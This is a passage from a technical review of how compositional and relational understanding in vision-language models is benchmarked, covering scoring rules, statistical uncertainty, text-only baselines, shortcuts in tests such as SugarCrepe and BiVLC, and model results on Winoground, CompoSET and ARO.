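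Zhu and colleagues tried a weaker assumption by mixing all of Winoground's images and captions together and looking for the best overall one-to-one matching. SigLIP-B16 then reached an accuracy of 44.38%, which they point out is far above its group score. This isn't evidence that SigLIP uses relations, because a model that found the right item from its general subject and then guessed between the item's two captions would get 50%. On ColorSwap the same method gave 88%, which is too high to be explained by matching subjects and guessing.

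Even the group score is a lenient test of a deployed classifier. A model passes an item if any threshold separates the item's right combinations from its wrong ones, and that threshold can differ from item to item. A deployed classifier has to use the same threshold for every item. Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the classifier labels both members correctly using that one threshold.

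*NaturalBench* tried to correct generative models' bias towards particular answers by adjusting the threshold between those answers. Without using the way images and questions were grouped, no correction got the model InternVL2-8B above 25.5% of items with all four answers right. Choosing the best threshold separately for each item raised the figure to 58.6%. The model's scores therefore contained much of the information needed to answer correctly, but that information couldn't have been used on inputs that arrived one at a time.

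So group match is the better rule for testing whether a model detects a relation at all, but it is a poor predictor of how well the model will work in use.

### How much 400 items can show

Scores from a small test are also uncertain. If a model's true pass rate is p and the test has n independent items, its measured score will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p about 95% of the time. With Winoground's 400 items, a random guesser would usually have a group score between 13.0% and 20.3%, a text or image score between 20.8% and 29.2%, and a group match between 45.1% and 54.9%. The best group score in Winoground's original tests was 14.5%, by a model called VinVL, which can't be told apart from chance. CLIP's 8% is clearly below it, and SigLIP-B16's group match of 67% is clearly above 50%.

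Thrush and colleagues instead divided the items into four sets of 100 and calculated their intervals from the spread of the four scores. This gave VinVL an interval from 6.65% to 22.35% and another model, UNITER, a much narrower one from 8.45% to 12.55%. The formula above gives both models a margin of 3 to 3.5 points. Four scores are too few for a stable estimate of the spread, so the difference in width probably means little.

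Scores on subsets are much less certain. On the 45 role swaps in *CompoSET*, the margin around a chance group score is 11 points either way. The simple formula is also unreliable for scores near zero, because it gives a margin of exactly zero for a model that fails all 45. The Wilson interval is better for such cases and gives a range from 0% to 7.9%.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but pairs made from the same scene tend to be hard or easy together. To allow for this, *CompoSET* resampled its 80 scenes with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each scene's items together, and recalculated the scores each time. The resulting intervals were 27% to 71% wider than those that treated every item as independent. A harm test that reused a few meme templates would have the same problem.

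### When the order of the options affects the answer

Some tests show a generative model two options and ask it to choose, instead of calculating a score for each. The model may then favour one position. In *CompoSET*, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the image that fitted a caption 76.5% of the time when the correct image came first, and 30.0% when it came second. The average is about 53%, barely better than guessing, but a test that always put the correct image first would have made the model look fairly capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option instead.

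Counterbalancing corrects for position bias by asking every question twice, once with the options in each order, and averaging the results. A model that always picks the first option then gets exactly half of its answers right. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right in both orders, so the same model scores zero.

Asking for choices also changes the chance level. With four similarity scores, a random guesser passes the group score 1/6 of the time because the scores are linked, with each one used in two comparisons. A model that guesses separately on each of four questions gets all four right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. If it must also be right in both orders, the chance falls to 1/256. A group score of 12% would therefore be below chance for a dual encoder but almost twice the chance level for a model that answers each of the four questions once.

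## Checking the test for shortcuts of its own

A test built to expose shortcuts can contain shortcuts itself. The wrong captions may be longer than the right ones, or the wrong images may show traces of the program that generated them. A test can also underrate a model if the answer depends on a detail too small for the model to detect. The two-by-two design cancels any cue in the image alone or the text alone, but many tests have only one image per item. Anyone who uses such a test should audit it before trusting its scores, high or low.

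### Run the test without the picture

A blind baseline is a model that gets only one of the two inputs. Its score shows how much of the test a model can solve without relating the image to the text. *HNC* (2026) describes an easy way to blind an existing image-text model, which is to replace the image features with zeros and leave the text unchanged. But the model wasn't trained on such inputs and may respond oddly to them, so a low score doesn't prove that the test is free of shortcuts. Models built for text alone are a better check.

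The cheapest text-only baseline picks the shorter caption. The next cheapest picks the caption that a language model finds likelier. For a caption C made of the tokens (words or parts of words) c₁ to cₙ, the log-likelihood is

log P(C) = log P(c₁) + log P(c₂ | c₁) + … + log P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

Each extra token lowers this total, so it favours short captions. Dividing the total by n removes that advantage and gives a measure of how plausible the wording is.

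Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, ran this check on ARO, the word-order test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, using the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that cannot process images. In the two parts of ARO with scrambled captions, GPT-2 picked the right caption out of five about 95% and 96% of the time, while CLIP, which had the picture, scored 48% and 59%. In the relations part, which has two captions per image, GPT-2 scored 85% and CLIP 60%. A typical item there is a choice between "the plate is on the table" and "the table is on the plate", which people can guess correctly without seeing the picture.

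Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found the same weakness in other tests. They used two text models that don't see the images, one to rate how plausible a sentence is and another to rate its grammar. On nine of ten tasks from existing tests, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Simple rules had produced the wrong captions, and many made no sense, such as "Olives and grape inside a plate."

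A high blind score shows that a model could solve the test without the picture, but not that any particular model does. To find out how much a model gains from likely wording, Wu and colleagues looked only at items where three language models, on average, rated the wrong caption as more likely, about 15% of the total. On the part of ARO about properties, one version of BLIP scored 88.6% overall and 88.1% on these hard items, so likely wording cannot explain its success. A version of CLIP fine-tuned to reject captions with swapped words scored 74.9% overall but only 61.7% on the hard items, close to ordinary CLIP's 57.9%.

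### Why filtering did not cure SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these cues. ChatGPT rewrote captions from the COCO photo collection by replacing, swapping or adding something, with instructions to keep each sentence sensible and grammatical. People then checked that each new caption was really false. (If "a man and a child" becomes "a man and a girl", both captions may be true.)

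Finally, the researchers applied a filter they call adversarial refinement. For each item, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the right caption's, and did the same for grammar. They used these two differences to place the item on a grid centred on zero. Each cell has a mirror image on the other side of zero, where the differences are the same size but favour the opposite caption. For each pair of mirrored cells, the researchers randomly discarded items from the fuller cell until both held the same number. After that, picking the more plausible or more grammatical caption gave the right answer about half the time. On the finished test, the plausibility model scored between 49.2% and 49.6% in every category, and the grammar model scored 50%.

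Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 tests, including SugarCrepe. They trained a captioning model on a large web collection, fine-tuned it on COCO, and gave it only the two captions of each SugarCrepe item. It picked the caption with the higher likelihood per token. They also tried the language model LLaMA, using the total log-likelihood. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and chance is 50%.

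| Kind of wrong caption | CLIP, with the picture | LLaMA, text only | Blind captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Adds a property | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Replaces an object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Replaces a property | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaces a relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Swaps two objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Swaps two properties | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
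| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

Length explains LLaMA's success in the first two rows, since adding something makes a caption longer. When the researchers divided the likelihood by length, LLaMA's score on added objects fell to 16.3%. A score that low is as much of a warning as a high one, because reversing the model's choices would give 83.7%. The swap rows are more troubling for a test of relations, because the blind captioner got about three quarters of them right even though the two captions have much the same words and length. CLIP was ahead only where the wrong caption replaced an object or a property, where a model can often succeed by checking what is in the picture.

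Udandarao and colleagues trace all this to one cause, distributional asymmetry, which means that the right and wrong captions come from different sources. People wrote the right ones for COCO, and ChatGPT produced the wrong ones. A model can therefore identify the right caption from any feature that distinguishes the two kinds of writing. Fine-tuning the captioner on COCO raised its average from 79.0% to 82.4%, presumably because it learned the style of the people who wrote the right captions.

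The filter balanced two measurements, but captions from two sources can differ in many other ways. In the audit, the grammar model used for filtering scored 52.7%, close to chance. Two other models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a larger language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%. On added objects, the filtering model scored 46.2% and the other three scored between 88.5% and 97.2%. Udandarao and colleagues describe the problem as reliance on a single filtering model, but SugarCrepe used two, and adding a third would have balanced only one more measurement.

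SugarCrepe is still in use. *CompoSET* reports scores on it for 14 dual encoders, ranging from 78.6% to 84.9%. The blind captioner, which gets no picture, averages about 84% when categories are weighted by their number of items, so none of those encoders is clearly ahead of it.

### Train a blind model on the test

An ordinary blind baseline finds cues that a model already knows how to use. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stronger check that finds cues a model could learn. It works as follows:

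1. Split the test's items at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and right answers of four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the fifth.

The model's gain from training shows how much the test's answers follow patterns in its own text. Brown and colleagues tried this with the language model Qwen2-7B on tests that ask questions about images or videos. Before training, its blind score, without the images or videos, was 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that require the picture. Training raised the score to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5% on MMStar, a difference that the similar scores before training didn't reveal.

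The patterns can be simple. In another test, CV-Bench, many questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

The stronger check, training a model to find patterns in the test, doesn't replace the ordinary check of running a model without the images. On MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, training did not raise Qwen2-7B's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o probably relied on prior knowledge, which studying the test's patterns would not reveal.

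Both members of a minimal pair should be in the same part of the data, along with everything else made from the same scene. Otherwise the blind model may infer an answer from a near-copy in its training data.

If the check finds a problem, the test's makers can remove the items that the blind model answers most confidently. Doing so is almost certain to lower the blind score, so they should also remove the same number of items at random from the original test and compare the results. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4.

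### Look for traces of the image generator

Where a test mixes real photographs with generated pictures, a model may be able to answer by source alone. Even the two-by-two design leaves this open in BiVLC, where a model can match the human caption with the photograph and the AI caption with the AI image. Miranda and colleagues measured how far this would get a model. They trained one detector for generated images and another for generated captions. The image detector was right every time, while the caption detector was right 57% of the time. They then used the two together to answer the test:

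| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by source | 66.69% | 19.64% | 19.64% |
| CLIP | 75.83% | 52.40% | 49.06% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |

For the text score, the fair comparison is 50%, not 25%. The real image is always known, so the system only has to pick the more natural-looking caption, and that one choice determines both answers. For the image score, the system must label each caption separately as human- or machine-written, and the caption detector often gave both the same label.

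The shortcut fails on BiVLC only because generated captions are hard to recognise one at a time, so a better caption detector would score higher. The shortcut mostly fails under the group score, but it would often succeed under the looser group match, which compares the total scores of the two possible pairings. Suppose the system gives each caption a number q for how natural it looks, with q₁ for the original caption and q₂ for the generated one. It then scores a caption as q with the real photograph and −q with the generated picture. The correct pairing has the higher total whenever q₁ > q₂, so the group match would equal the text score, 66.69%.

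Every image in SugarCrepe is a real photograph, so the caption detector only needs to pick the more natural caption. It got 74.59% right, almost the same as CLIP's 76.56%.

The remedy is to make both images in a pair the same way, and both captions the same way. *CompoSET* comes close, since the same two models produced all its pictures and captions, but the second picture in each pair is an edited version of the first. It would be worth training one detector to tell the original pictures from the edited ones, and another to tell their captions apart.

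### Check that each item tests composition

A test without shortcuts can still measure the wrong thing. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 Winoground items to find out what each one requires. One of them studied every item, took 29 pages of notes and tagged the items based on the patterns that emerged. The others checked the tags, and the group discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

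| Tag | Items | Why the item got it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | A shared word changes its meaning or is part of a fixed expression, such as "banana split" |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | Judged alone, a caption fits both pictures or fits neither very well |
| Visually difficult | 38 | A deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | A picture is unrealistic or very odd |
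| Unusual text | 50 | A caption is awkward, ungrammatical or misspelt, such as "the water rests below the sail" |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer needs outside knowledge, such as that lizards are cold-blooded |

Some items have several tags, and 171 have none. CLIP's scores varied greatly by tag. It beat chance on all three scores (text, image and group) only for the non-compositional items, which don't require a model to recognize how the same things are arranged. On the 38 visually difficult items, its image and group scores were zero. Many image-text models shrink pictures before processing them, so the deciding detail may have been lost before the model could process any relations.

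The three models that Diwan and colleagues tested also did badly on the 171 untagged items, so these flaws don't fully explain the poor results on Winoground. But when a model fails a tagged item, the cause may be the flaw rather than a failure to understand relations.

Miranda and colleagues cite the 171 as the number of Winoground items that measure compositional reasoning, and Diwan and colleagues describe them similarly. That seems too strict. Only 30 items fail to test composition at all, and an unusual picture can test it very well. Knowing which things usually appear together gives the right answer for familiar scenes, so a tree in a shopping cart is useful partly because it is odd. It makes more sense to drop items with an illegible detail or a caption that fits both pictures, and to report the rest by tag, as Diwan and colleagues recommend. Dropping items also makes scores less precise.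 With only 171 items, the margin around a chance group score grows from 3.7 points to 5.6.

A harm classifier often needs outside knowledge, since moderation involves recognising slurs and symbols. The test should include items that need such knowledge, but they need a control that checks whether the classifier has it. Otherwise, a classifier that doesn't know a symbol will look like one that ignores the relation.

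### Measure people under the right conditions

A human score shows whether the items are solvable and sets a target for models. Both uses depend on how people took the test. For Winoground, Thrush and colleagues hired crowd workers who had passed a ten-question trial. At least ten workers judged each image-caption combination, and its score was the share who said the image and caption matched.

People reached a group score of 85.5% overall but only 41% on the items tagged as pragmatic, where one caption is just the better fit. The method makes such items hard to pass, and Diwan and colleagues point out that even a perfect respondent could get zero on one. If a caption is literally true of both pictures, careful workers will say yes to both. Both pairings then score 1, and the item fails because the right pairing has to score higher.

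The 41% is also imprecise. Thrush and colleagues count 24 pragmatic items, but no whole number out of 24 gives the reported 41.18%. The figure probably comes from a smaller group, since it matches 7 out of 17. For 7 out of 17, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

Miranda and colleagues had annotators choose the better of two captions for each image and the better of two images for each caption in 500 BiVLC items. The annotators reached a group score of 86.8%. This isn't an upper limit on human ability, because the study didn't average several people's scores and one careless answer out of four fails the item. If mistakes are independent, an error rate of 3.5% per question is enough to produce that result.

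Forced choice is better for checking whether items are sound, because it shows whether people can find the intended answer when they have all the material. Having people judge one combination at a time is a fairer comparison for a harm classifier, which has no second post to compare with. If people disagree about a post when they see it on its own, the pair needs rewriting before anyone counts the classifier's answer as a mistake.

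### What the two-by-two design already provides

Udandarao and colleagues make four recommendations to people who build tests. One is to make models match several images and captions at once and to use a measure like the group score. The two-by-two design does both automatically.

They also advise taking right and wrong material from the same source. Winoground does this, since the same four experts wrote all the captions and every photograph came from one agency. BiVLC does not, although it has the same two-by-two form.

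They also recommend several right or wrong captions for each image, so that a simple rule is less likely to succeed. A two-by-two item has only one right caption and one wrong caption for each image. *CompoSET* goes further by including many edits of each scene, but it scores them one pair at a time.

Finally, they warn against relying on one model to filter out bad items. The two-by-two design makes filtering less necessary, because a model that reads only the captions gets a text score of zero, however different the captions are. A test loses this protection when it reports each choice separately. On BiVLC, a model that always preferred the caption written by a person would get every original photograph right and every generated picture wrong, so its score on the photographs alone would be perfect.

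## What current models score

In 2022, Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of 12 models on Winoground, and none reached the 16.67% group score expected from random guessing. The best, a fusion model called VinVL, scored 14.50%, and CLIP scored 8.00%. CLIP's score overstates how well it handles composition, because ten of its 32 passes came from 26 items such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire", many of which have short captions that barely test composition. On the other 374 items, CLIP passed 5.9%.

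Dual encoders have hardly improved on Winoground since then. In October 2026, *CompoSET* reported group scores for 22 of them, the highest being 15.2%. Generative models have improved a lot. In March 2026, Bhattacharya measured 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a fairly small open model, compared with 85.5% for people. Fusion models have received less attention. BLIP scored 20.0% in Bhattacharya's tests, but 400 items are too few to distinguish that score from chance. *BEiTScore* (2026), a small fusion model for judging captions, also beat VinVL.

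### Dual encoders on single edits

A large version of SigLIP-2, SigLIP's successor, had the best group score on the 1,776 edited pairs of *CompoSET*, at 13.9%. Its 95% interval, which allows for pairs that share a scene, is 12.4% to 15.5%. This interval and those of the other 21 encoders are entirely below chance.

The same SigLIP-2 model scored 49.5% on BiVLC and 39.7% on ColorSwap. *CompoSET* concludes that much of the recent progress on such tests is probably an artefact of image pairs that differ in too many ways. The tests also contain different kinds of edit, so image control can't explain the whole gap. The tests clearly don't measure the same ability. Across three versions of SigLIP-2, from smallest to largest, the score on the edited pairs rises from 11.3% to 13.6% to 13.9%, while the score on BiVLC falls from 57.6% to 52.8% to 49.5%. Choosing among these versions by BiVLC score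 would therefore select the one that does worst on the edited pairs.

The average of 13.9% hides large differences between kinds of edit. These are group scores in percent, pooled over short, medium and long captions:

| Edit | CLIP B/32 | SigLIP-2 SO400M | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one colour | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Swap two colours | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| Change one material | 1.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
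| Swap two materials | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Change an action | 7.9 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Swap two roles | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Move one object | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Swap two objects' positions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Remove an object | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Some of these failures have little to do with binding. To notice that a bottle is missing, a model only needs to detect bottles and understand a caption containing "no bottle", yet SigLIP-2 passed 1.0% of such items. A low overall score therefore shows that an encoder misses many kinds of small changes. Only comparing scores on changes with scores on swaps gives evidence about binding in particular.

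The 22 encoders scored between 17.2% and 52.4% on colour changes, but 21 of them scored at most 5.8% on colour swaps. Every encoder also did better on material changes than on material swaps. In a swap, the two captions share their words and the two pictures share their colours, which should keep the caption and image effects small. Scores were still lower on swaps, so the interaction between image and caption must have shrunk more than those effects did.

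The contrast most relevant to judging harm is between actions and roles. SigLIP-2 passed nearly half the items in which a person does something different, but only 3.0% of those in which two people or animals trade roles. It can often detect which action is taking place but not who performs it. The role score comes from only 45 image pairs, each with three lengths of caption, and the images are less tightly controlled than for most other edits. Still, none of the 14 encoders with published results for each edit scored above 3.0% on role swaps.

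DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions, is the one exception on colour swaps. It scored 18.6%, about what random scores would give. It did no better than the other models on swaps of material, role or position.

Difficulty also depended on the scene. Seventeen of the 80 scenes were hard for at least half of the encoders, and the same kind of edit could be easy in one scene and hard in another. A test of a relation therefore needs many scenes as well as many edits.

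### Do encoders prefer the wrong assignment?

Small interactions of either sign could explain the very low colour-swap scores that *CompoSET* attributes to a preference for the wrong assignment. To see how small they would have to be, take an encoder with no preference, and suppose that the image effect a and the caption effect b are typically r times as large as the interaction d. If all three are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected group score is

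(1/π) × arcsin(1 / (1 + r²))

This gives the familiar 16.7% if r = 1, 6.4% if r = 2, and 3.2% if r = 3. Three of the 14 encoders scored exactly 3.2% on colour swaps, so interactions a third the size of the other effects would be enough to produce their scores.

A tendency to favour wrong answers would also lower the group score, so that score alone cannot show whether a model has one. Other tests make such a tendency unlikely. *Auto-Comp*, from February 2026, gave 20 dual encoders a picture of two coloured objects and two captions, one with the colours swapped. All 20 picked the right caption more than half the time, with scores from 54.9% to 76.4%. An encoder that favoured the swapped caption would score below 50%. SigLIP-B16 also had a group match of 88% on ColorSwap.

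Those pictures are simpler than the *CompoSET* scenes, where an object detector found about 21 objects per image in a sample. Encoders may behave differently in such crowded pictures, and the share of colour swaps with a positive d would show whether they do. Until someone publishes that figure, the better explanation is that encoders weakly represent which colour belongs to which object, and that larger image and caption effects mask this.

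### More objects and repeated words

The encoders show weak binding with two objects and almost none with three. In *Auto-Comp*, the 20 encoders chose among all six ways of assigning three colours to three objects. Their accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 20.1%, and guessing gives 16.7%.

Scores also depended on the setting. When images showed two objects on a white background, encoders chose correctly between captions such as "a table on top of a chair" and "a chair on top of a table" 53.9% to 59.1% of the time. In realistic scenes with more natural captions, they chose correctly 61.5% to 76.9% of the time. For colours, realistic scenes were slightly harder than white backgrounds when both showed the same combinations of objects, presumably because realistic backgrounds contain colours of their own.

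*Auto-Comp* also claims that models have a deeper flaw than bag-of-words behaviour, which is a tendency to favour captions that repeat an object or a colour. Its harder test adds wrong captions of this kind, such as "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. Scores for two-object colour items fell to between 25.2% and 54.3%, which the paper attributes to this tendency.

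At least part of the drop comes from the number of options. There are 15 wrong captions here instead of one, so guessing gives 6.25% instead of 50%. The errors also don't suggest that repetition is especially misleading. The 12 wrong captions that repeat something accounted for 53% of the errors. Captions with swapped colours accounted for the other 47%, although there are at most three of them. Per caption, swaps led to at least three and a half times as many errors as repetitions.

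(The recipe for the 15 captions would also produce "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true. People got 97.5% of the white-background items right, so the test presumably did not count that choice as wrong.)

Even so, the extra captions expose a real weakness. The best dual encoder's accuracy fell by about 20 points when the number of captions rose from two to 16. People were equally accurate in both cases, as anyone who knew which object had which colour would be.

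Dual encoders can detect many single changes, and the better ones can sometimes match two colours to the right objects in a simple picture. No encoder in these tests could reliably tell who was doing what to whom. Anyone who builds a harm classifier on a dual encoder's similarity score should assume that it misses reversed roles until a test on the relevant content shows otherwise.

### Generative models on the same edits

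*CompoSET* also tested six generative models on 200 of its items. It asked the three commercial models to choose the better caption for each image and the better image for each caption, counterbalancing the order of the options. It scored the three open models by the average log-likelihood per token that they gave the caption after processing the image.

| Model | Method | Text score | Image score | Group score |
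|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Choices | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Choices | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Choices | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| BLIP-2 | Likelihood | 5.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Likelihood | 30.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Likelihood | 36.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chance on the group score is 6.25% when the choices are made separately, so Haiku's 13.0% and Gemini's 12.0% are about twice chance. SigLIP-2's 13.9% is below chance, because chance is higher for a dual encoder. The commercial models also had an advantage over a dual encoder, because they received both options together and could compare them.

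Sonnet's 42.5% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the small sample does not explain its lead over the others. Part of the lead may come from Sonnet's role in making the test. Sonnet wrote the captions and corrected them against the original pictures, so they match what it detects there. Other models did not have this advantage, though Sonnet could still fail on the edited pictures.

The likelihood method makes the open models look worse than they are. Qwen2-VL's text score is above the 25% expected by chance, but its image score is close to zero. A caption's likelihood depends heavily on the picture for reasons unrelated to whether the two match, so the same picture usually gets the higher score for both captions. This is the main reason the group score is only 0.5%.

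### Generative models on other pair tests

In March 2026, Bhattacharya reported Winoground scores of 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older generative model, and 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-4.1 reached 69.75% in the earlier comparison by Zhu and colleagues. A two-step prompt raised Qwen's score to 66.0%, a gain of 13 items out of 400. A program first broke each caption into short statements of who does what to what. Qwen then picked the statements that seemed relevant to the picture and used them to judge whether the caption fitted. Simply adding such statements to the prompt lowered LLaVA's score from 27.5% to 20.3%.

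Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in the captions but scored Qwen against the original answers. Qwen's group score fell to 43.0%. This does not show how often Qwen ignored the roles, because many Winoground items depend on an adjective or a number rather than the order of subject and object. If every item had depended on that order, a model that identified the roles correctly would have scored nearly zero.

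The clearest evidence that generative models can bind comes from simple pictures. *Auto-Comp* tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B on its colour swaps. With three objects and six possible captions, they chose the right caption 82.5% to 89.8% of the time, whereas no dual encoder exceeded 20.1%. The generative models scored lower on positions, at 41.2% to 55.4% for three objects on a white background. In the harder colour test, with two objects on a white background and 15 wrong captions, they scored 66.0% to 74.8%, more than 20 points below people.

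*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, June 2026) tested models, including newer commercial ones, on 700 ambiguous sentences such as "a horse and a bird flying", where the horse may or may not be flying. Each sentence has two or three pictures, one for each meaning. The model must choose the meaning that matches each picture, and it passes a sentence only if it gets every picture right. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.7%, GPT-5.2 passed 67.1%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, passed 64.3%.

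These figures resemble text scores more than group scores, because the model chooses between descriptions of a picture, never between pictures. A model that guessed would pass a quarter of the sentences with two meanings. Two people who chose a meaning for each picture picked the intended one 92.9% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would get both pictures right for about 86% of two-picture sentences, and Gemini's score is not far below that ceiling.

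The averages again combine very different scores. Gemini passed 94% of the sentences in which a verb phrase could describe either of two things, and GPT-5.2 passed 90%. When "and" or "or" could group the words in several ways, Gemini passed 60% and GPT-5.2 passed 31%. Those sentences are harder to pass because each has three meanings, but Lee and colleagues also found low scores for sentences with words left out, most of which have only two meanings. GPT-5.2 passed 37% of these.

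Accuracy on single questions can make models look better than they are. In May 2026, *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* reported that 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answered between 63.7% and 79.8% of individual *NaturalBench* questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. InternVL2-8B scored 74.2%, but in the original *NaturalBench* experiments it got all four answers right on no more than about a quarter of items unless the researchers set a separate threshold for each item. Newer versions did not always score higher. InternVL-3.5 scored 71.4%, below the 79.8% of its predecessor, InternVL-3.0.

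Generative models as a group score well above dual encoders on relations, but individual generative models vary widely. On the same 200 edited pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed more than three times as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best models could do at the end of 2026. The scores also measure only how well models describe and match ordinary pictures. A harm classifier fine-tuned from one of these models has a different task and may have lost the ability to recognize relations or never used it, so its operator has to test the classifier itself.

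## Finding out why a model fails

An engineer can't tell from a low score on role swaps what to repair. The training may not have rewarded the use of relations. One of the encoders may discard them, or both may keep them in forms that the final comparison can't match. These faults need different repairs, and retraining an encoder takes far more compute than adding a small layer on top of it.

### What contrastive training rewards

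Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. Their test, ARO, has four tasks. In 23,937 cases, a model chooses between a relation and its reverse, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". In another 28,748, two objects trade properties, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". The other two tasks offer a caption from COCO or Flickr30k alongside four versions with the words rearranged. These are the percentages of correct answers:

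| Model | Relations | Properties | Word order, COCO | Word order, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 60 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 | 47 |
| Flava | 24 | 73 | 4 | 13 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The relations score weights 48 relations equally, which hides how badly the models did on the most common ones. Nearly two thirds of the cases concern left and right, and all four models scored between 49% and 52% on those. The models did badly even though the text alone contains clues to many of the right answers, as GPT-2's higher scores on relations and word order showed.

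The same models do much better at retrieval, and the shuffling experiment helps explain why. On the COCO test, these are the percentages of images for which the top-ranked caption was right:

| Model | Nothing shuffled | All words shuffled | Nine image patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 81.4 | 69.0 | 59.4 |
| X-VLM | 79.1 | 63.3 | 46.3 |
| CLIP | 50.3 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| Flava | 45.4 | 33.8 | 18.2 |

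With the words shuffled, BLIP lost about 15% of its retrieval score and CLIP lost about a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these losses marginal, which fits BLIP better than CLIP. Some of the loss may come from how unusual scrambled text is rather than from the missing word order. Even so, the words alone provide most of what CLIP needs for retrieval.

Contrastive training is retrieval within a batch, so it offers the same way out. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little a model gains by learning more. Lo's simplified training compares the right caption with one wrong caption. If the right caption leads by m, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When the wrong caption has the same words, a bag-of-words model has m = 0 and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Perfect binding could bring that close to zero. If a share π of the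 wrong captions have the same words as the right one, binding therefore lowers the average loss by at most

π × log 2

plus a term that becomes negligible when the other captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words, the gain is less than 0.00007. Lo also proves that getting every binding backwards adds little more to the loss, so training hardly discourages that either. CLIP compares each image with thousands of captions at once, so the exact figures don't carry over, but captions with the same words are still rare.

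An experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues supports this account. They trained CLIP further on COCO, which raised its relations score from 59% to 63%. When they added swapped captions and look-alike images to the same training, the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81%.

### Where the relation gets lost

A weak incentive doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about relations. For a dual encoder, a little algebra shows where to look. Let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors of an item's two images, and v₁ and v₂ those of its captions, all scaled to length 1. The interaction d, the part of the scores that depends on the combination of image and text, is then

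d = (u₁ − u₂) · (v₁ − v₂) / 4

This is near zero if the image encoder gives both images almost the same vector, or if the text encoder gives both captions almost the same vector. It is also near zero if the two differences point in unrelated directions, in which case the joining step is at fault.

Lo measured the distance between v₁ and v₂ for colour swaps in 18 text encoders and found averages from 0.195 to 0.321. One CLIP model averaged 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97. The two captions' vectors are close but not identical, so the swap changes these encoders' output. But distance alone can't show whether a difference is useful. Two image vectors, for example, may be far apart only because the backgrounds differ.

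Diwan and colleagues investigated why CLIP and two fusion models, UNITER and LXMERT, fail on Winoground. They began by having each model rank all 800 images for each caption. Recall at k is the share of captions whose correct image ranks in the top k.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.9 | 54.4 | 72.4 | 81.3 |
| UNITER | 20.1 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| LXMERT | 5.9 | 10.1 | 18.6 | 26.5 |

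A model can get a perfect top-two score without telling an item's two images apart, because it only has to rank both above the rest. CLIP often found the right item, but when the right image was in its top two, CLIP ranked that image first about 60% of the time, little better than chance. LXMERT usually failed to find the item at all, so its failure on Winoground provides little evidence about how it handles relations.

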